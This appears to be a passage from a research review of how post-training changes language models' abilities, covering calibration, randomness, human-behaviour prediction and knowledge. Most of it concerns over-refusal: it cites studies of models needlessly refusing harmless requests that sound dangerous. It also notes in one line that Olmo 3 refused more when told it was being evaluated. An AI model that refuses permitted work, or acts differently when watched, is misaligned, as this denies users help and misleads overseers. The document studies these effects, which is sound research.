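The same methods apply to refusal, an ability that safety training might add or only make more common. Some evidence suggests that base models can already refuse. Lin and colleagues made the Llama 2 70B base model almost as safe as a chat model without showing it any refusals, and Burnat and Davidson's judge labeled many of the Olmo 3 base model's answers as refusals. The Olmo result is weaker evidence because that model's pretraining data very probably included refusals.

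Evidence about the internal mechanism is more tentative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a pretrained model might have features for an assistant refusing a request, and that fine-tuning might adjust these to depend more on what the user asked. Minder and colleagues found refusal features in Gemma's chat version, but these could be adjusted pretrained features or entirely new ones. A direct test would be to steer a base model with a refusal direction found in its own activations and check whether it then declines ordinary requests.

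If base models can already refuse, safety training may mostly change when they refuse, much as reinforcement learning seems to change when they use reasoning steps. Safety training can often be undone, which is another reason to suspect that many of the abilities a model refuses to use are suppressed rather than lost.

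## What comparisons of real models have found

Post-training usually raises a model's scores on exam questions. But comparisons of open models show that fine-tuned versions are often worse than their base models at predicting what people will do, behaving unpredictably, and judging how likely their own answers are to be right. Needless refusals are the side effect most clearly linked to training on safety examples. Most of these findings are provisional because few of the studies tried equally hard to elicit an ability from both models.

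### Predicting what people do

A base model learns to continue text written by people, so it may be good at predicting their choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's session. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real word and another for an invented one. The model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each response the person made.

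The score is the average of −ln p, where p is that probability, so lower is better. Binz and colleagues compared each base model with its fine-tuned version using Cohen's d, the difference between the two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by an average d of 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14, and models trained to handle images by 0.07. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these differences are very small, but the base model scored better in almost every direct comparison.

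The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The chat format doesn't explain the gap, because the main results were produced without it, and adding it made the fine-tuned models' predictions worse.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuned models are less random than people. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A base model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61, while a fine-tuned model that gives it 99% scores a worse 1.39. If each model had to name one option, both would pick A and be right 70% of the time. If reduced randomness were the whole explanation, the fine-tuned models' top choices should be right as often as the base models'. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the fine-tuned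 models were less accurate there too, so post-training must also have changed which choice the models gave the highest probability.

Further training can also improve predictions. Researchers fine-tuned Centaur on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection of experiments. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. The loss in chat models therefore seems to come from what post-training rewards. But this result doesn't show whether similar training would bring a chat model back to its base model's level.

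In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller again. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", then calculated how well these correlated with people's choices. The base model's probabilities correlated better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The base model still did better about five times as often as the fine-tuned model, both when the two received the same plain prompt and when they both received the chat format.

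The fine-tuned models predicted people's choices better on simpler problems. Their predictions were the better ones about four times as often as the base models' in games with a single round, and about twice as often in choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of repeated games, before the players had any history. In single-round games, their predictions were closer to the choices that game theory recommends, which people often make in such games. In longer games, people also bluff, retaliate and return favours. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards what people ought to do.

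The lottery result partly conflicts with Psych-201, where Binz and colleagues found a loss in every area, including risky choices. The results may differ because the measures do. A correlation can be high even when the probabilities are too extreme, as long as they rise and fall with people's choices, but −ln p heavily penalises overconfidence.

The evidence best supports the view that post-training distorts the ability to predict human behaviour. The prompt changes tried so far on both base and post-trained models have not closed the gap between them. Shapira and colleagues tested ten wordings, including one that explicitly asked for a prediction of human behaviour, and the base model won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, nationality and other details, which changed the results by at most d = 0.02. Lightly training both models might still close the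 gap. Neither study separates the effect of safety examples from that of the rest of post-training, and the losses in reasoning and vision models suggest that safety training is not the only cause.

### Random choices and original poems

Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four fine-tuned versions of each. These were Meta's own chat model and three Tülu 3 checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after the full recipe.

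The simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. Across 1,500 answers per model, the base models chose the numbers much more evenly than the fine-tuned models, which strongly favored 7, as people often do. The base models also chose 7 most often, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models spread their choices more evenly than the base models did by avoiding repeats. They most often produced sequences with no repeated number, which happens only about once in 650 random sequences. Base models most often produced three repeats, the same as random sampling.

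West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game against an opponent that could see their probabilities. In the first game, the opponent played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In the second, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
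|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, preference-trained | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both made the models easier to beat. In rock paper scissors, the fine-tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

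For the last task, the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on everyday subjects. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with four contests for each criterion. The base model won all four for originality, none for pleasantness and one for preference. Preference was related to pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not to originality (−0.08). Training a model on people's preferences may therefore reward pleasant poems over original ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 12 contests and three models.

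West and Potts note that some of this loss may be good for safety, since unpredictable strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations. An auditor would have to decide whether being worse at bluffing is a fault. The loss is more clearly a drawback for a user who wants help choosing lottery numbers or writing an unusual poem.

"Distorted" fits these results best, because the fine-tuned models still attempt every task but their answers lean towards certain numbers, moves and styles. Adjusting the temperature to correct for differences in overall randomness did not remove the number bias. West and Potts did not search for prompts that might restore variety, and their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety data.

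### Knowing how sure to be

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because users may rely on a confident wrong answer about a medicine or a legal deadline.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsened its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern and attributes it partly to tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

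Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

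These are the averages for the six pairs on MMLU:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Fine-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in calibration error remains when both models get the same plain prompt, so it comes from the training and not from the chat format. The fine-tuned models were also worse calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them in three different ways how confident they were.

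Changing the prompt to present an answer as the user's instead of the model's own did improve the fine-tuned models' calibration, though they remained less well calibrated than the base models. The change lowered their confidence in the same answer by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

Open questions are harder to score because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) took 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the fine-tuned models were overconfident.

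Another comparison used three checkpoints from one line of training, based on Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version with direct preference optimization. This suggests that preference training made calibration worse, though the evidence comes from only one line of models.

A simplified example shows why the training method could matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's favourite is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of 70%, its average pretraining loss is

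−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model towards the correct figure. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite with probability c, the expected reward is

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c.

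This is highest when c is 1, so the training pushes the model to give its favourite answer every time, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On school word problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but many of its samples disagreed with that answer, so the model was underconfident. An auditor who lets only the fine-tuned model reason might therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of post-training.

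*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to paraphrases of a question than its base model. Overall, the evidence for worse calibration is strong and covers several model families. The errors mostly lean towards overconfidence, so the models' ability to judge their own certainty is distorted. These studies point to post-training, and probably preference training, as the cause, but they don't show that safety examples contribute.

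### Refusing harmless requests

To study needless refusals, researchers can start from a base model and control what safety data they add. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then resisted over 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, resisted 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Both kinds of refusal increased as training went on.

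To explain this, Lu and colleagues calculated how a training step on one prompt, x, affects the model's response to another prompt, x′. The change is roughly

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to a change in its weights. K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and it stayed high throughout training. Each step that taught the model to refuse the first kind therefore also made it more likely to refuse the second. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% for part of the training.

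Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model, before safety training, to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. The wording of the safety examples matters too. Kim and Kim tried removing the stock refusal, and also tried moving it from the start of each answer to the end. With the refusal at the end, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 39%.

The best results came from answers that had no stock refusal and explained what was wrong with the particular request. The model then answered 80% of the harmless questions and complied with only 4% to 5% of harmful ones. When the explanations didn't name the requested action, it answered 66% of the harmless questions. Removing the stock refusal barely changed the model's average score on six standard benchmarks, so the rate of wrongful refusals can change a lot without a matching change in general ability.

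Training on something other than safety can also cause needless refusals. Son and colleagues gave chat models two more rounds of training, in different orders. One taught them to refuse questions they could not answer. The other taught them to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that looked similar. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Extra training | MMLU | School mathematics | Trivia answered correctly | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
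|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 26.4 |
| Refusing unknown questions | 65.5 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 59.6 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 57.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 12.4 |
| Unknown questions, then unsafe requests | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe requests, then unknown questions | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 74.8 |

Ending with the safety round largely preserved the model's other abilities, while ending with the round on unknown questions damaged them and tripled the rate of needless refusals. Ending with the unknown-questions round was also worse for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, though by varying amounts. The safety round may have helped partly because it included practice at answering harmless questions, which corrected the excessive caution from the earlier round. All of these models started as chat models, so the results don't show what either round would do to a base model.

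Much of the fall in trivia scores came from refusals. The original Llama model attempted about 83% of the trivia questions and got 76% of its attempts right. The model with the worse order attempted 50% and got 84% of its attempts right. The lower score looks more like suppressed knowledge than lost knowledge, although the model may have attempted easier questions. The fall in mathematics scores is harder to explain without the number of refusals on that test.

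"Suppressed" is also the best verdict for the harmless requests themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing a few alarming words often brings the answer back, which supports this verdict. Safety examples are clearly one cause, but not the only one. The size of the effect can also depend on the prompt's context, since Olmo 3 refused more often when told it was in an evaluation.

### Factual knowledge and standard tests

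*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

On the MMLU results for the six pairs above, the same calculation for post-training as a whole gives 68.1 − 71.8, or −3.7 points. All six fine-tuned models did better than their base models, even with the same plain prompt.

An average score can hide losses, however, because it stays the same if a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. It counts a loss when only the base model got a question right, and a gain when only the fine-tuned model did.

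Lucky guesses inflate both counts. If a base model gets 70% of four-option questions right, and we assume that it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its 30% of wrong answers imply another 10% of lucky ones. If the fine-tuned model gets 25% wrong, about 10% × 25%, or 2.5% of all questions, will look like losses by chance. Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed losses, and make a similar correction to the gains. These are the corrected results for two instruction-tuned models, as a percentage of the questions in each group:

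| Group of questions | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| "Knowledge" | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| "Culture" | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| All groups | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The large losses in "Knowledge" and "Culture" are less alarming than they sound, because the culture group contains only two tasks, about sports and film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The science and liberal arts groups, which cover school and university subjects such as biology, law and history, are probably a better guide to factual knowledge. In those groups, gains were larger than or close to losses.

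The comparison also favours the fine-tuned models on MMLU, which supplies most of the questions in these subjects. The fine-tuned models could reason step by step, while the base models were given worked examples but had to answer directly. This may account for some of the gains in mathematics and science. The researchers also sampled answers at random, so some questions would switch between right and wrong even if the same model were tested twice. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time will be right on one run and wrong on the next 16% of the time. The correction for guessing doesn't remove these switches, but testing each model twice would show how common they are.

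Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent loss of knowledge may only mean that the test failed to elicit it, and that much of the gain probably comes from better use of existing knowledge. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that base models usually rank the factual words in a chat model's answer as the most likely next words. It is reasonable to conclude that fine-tuning left most factual knowledge untouched, though individual facts may have been lost.

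*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out that ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they miss the effect of safety training on answers to sensitive but harmless questions. It recommends measuring helpfulness on questions that sound dangerous. *CapTrack* (2026) found that further training on legal and medical material harmed models' robustness and default behaviour more than their factual knowledge.

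The Olmo 3 trial runs come closest to isolating how much safety data lowers benchmark scores, but in those runs the instruction-following examples lowered the coding score almost as much as the safety examples did. Safety material may lower scores less when it is added during pretraining. Tice and colleagues report that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining lowered the average score on seven common benchmarks by at most 4 points. This figure does not apply to training on refusals in post-training.

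### Verdicts by ability

In the last column, "not tested" means that no study above involved an equal effort to elicit the ability from both models. The last row is based on the repeated-sampling studies of reasoning.

| Ability | Best-supported verdict | Training implicated | Strength of evidence | Equal elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's choices | Distorted towards what people ought to do | Post-training as a whole | Strong that a gap exists, moderate on its cause | Prompts only |
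| Making random choices | Distorted towards favourites | Supervised and preference training | Moderate, from one model family | Not tested |
| Writing original poems | Distorted towards pleasant ones | Post-training as a whole | Weak, from 12 contests | Not tested |
| Judging its own confidence | Distorted towards overconfidence | Post-training, probably preference training | Strong | Prompts only |
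| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | Suppressed | Safety examples, and training to refuse unknown questions | Strong for models with up to 9 billion parameters | Not tested |
| Recalling facts | Mostly untouched | Post-training as a whole | Moderate | Not tested |
| Coding after added safety data | Undecided between suppressed and degraded | Safety examples, though other added data had a similar effect | Weak, from small trial runs | Not tested |
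| Solving mathematics problems | Mostly untouched but easier to bring out, with some ability added | Reinforcement learning | Strong for small open models | Repeated sampling |
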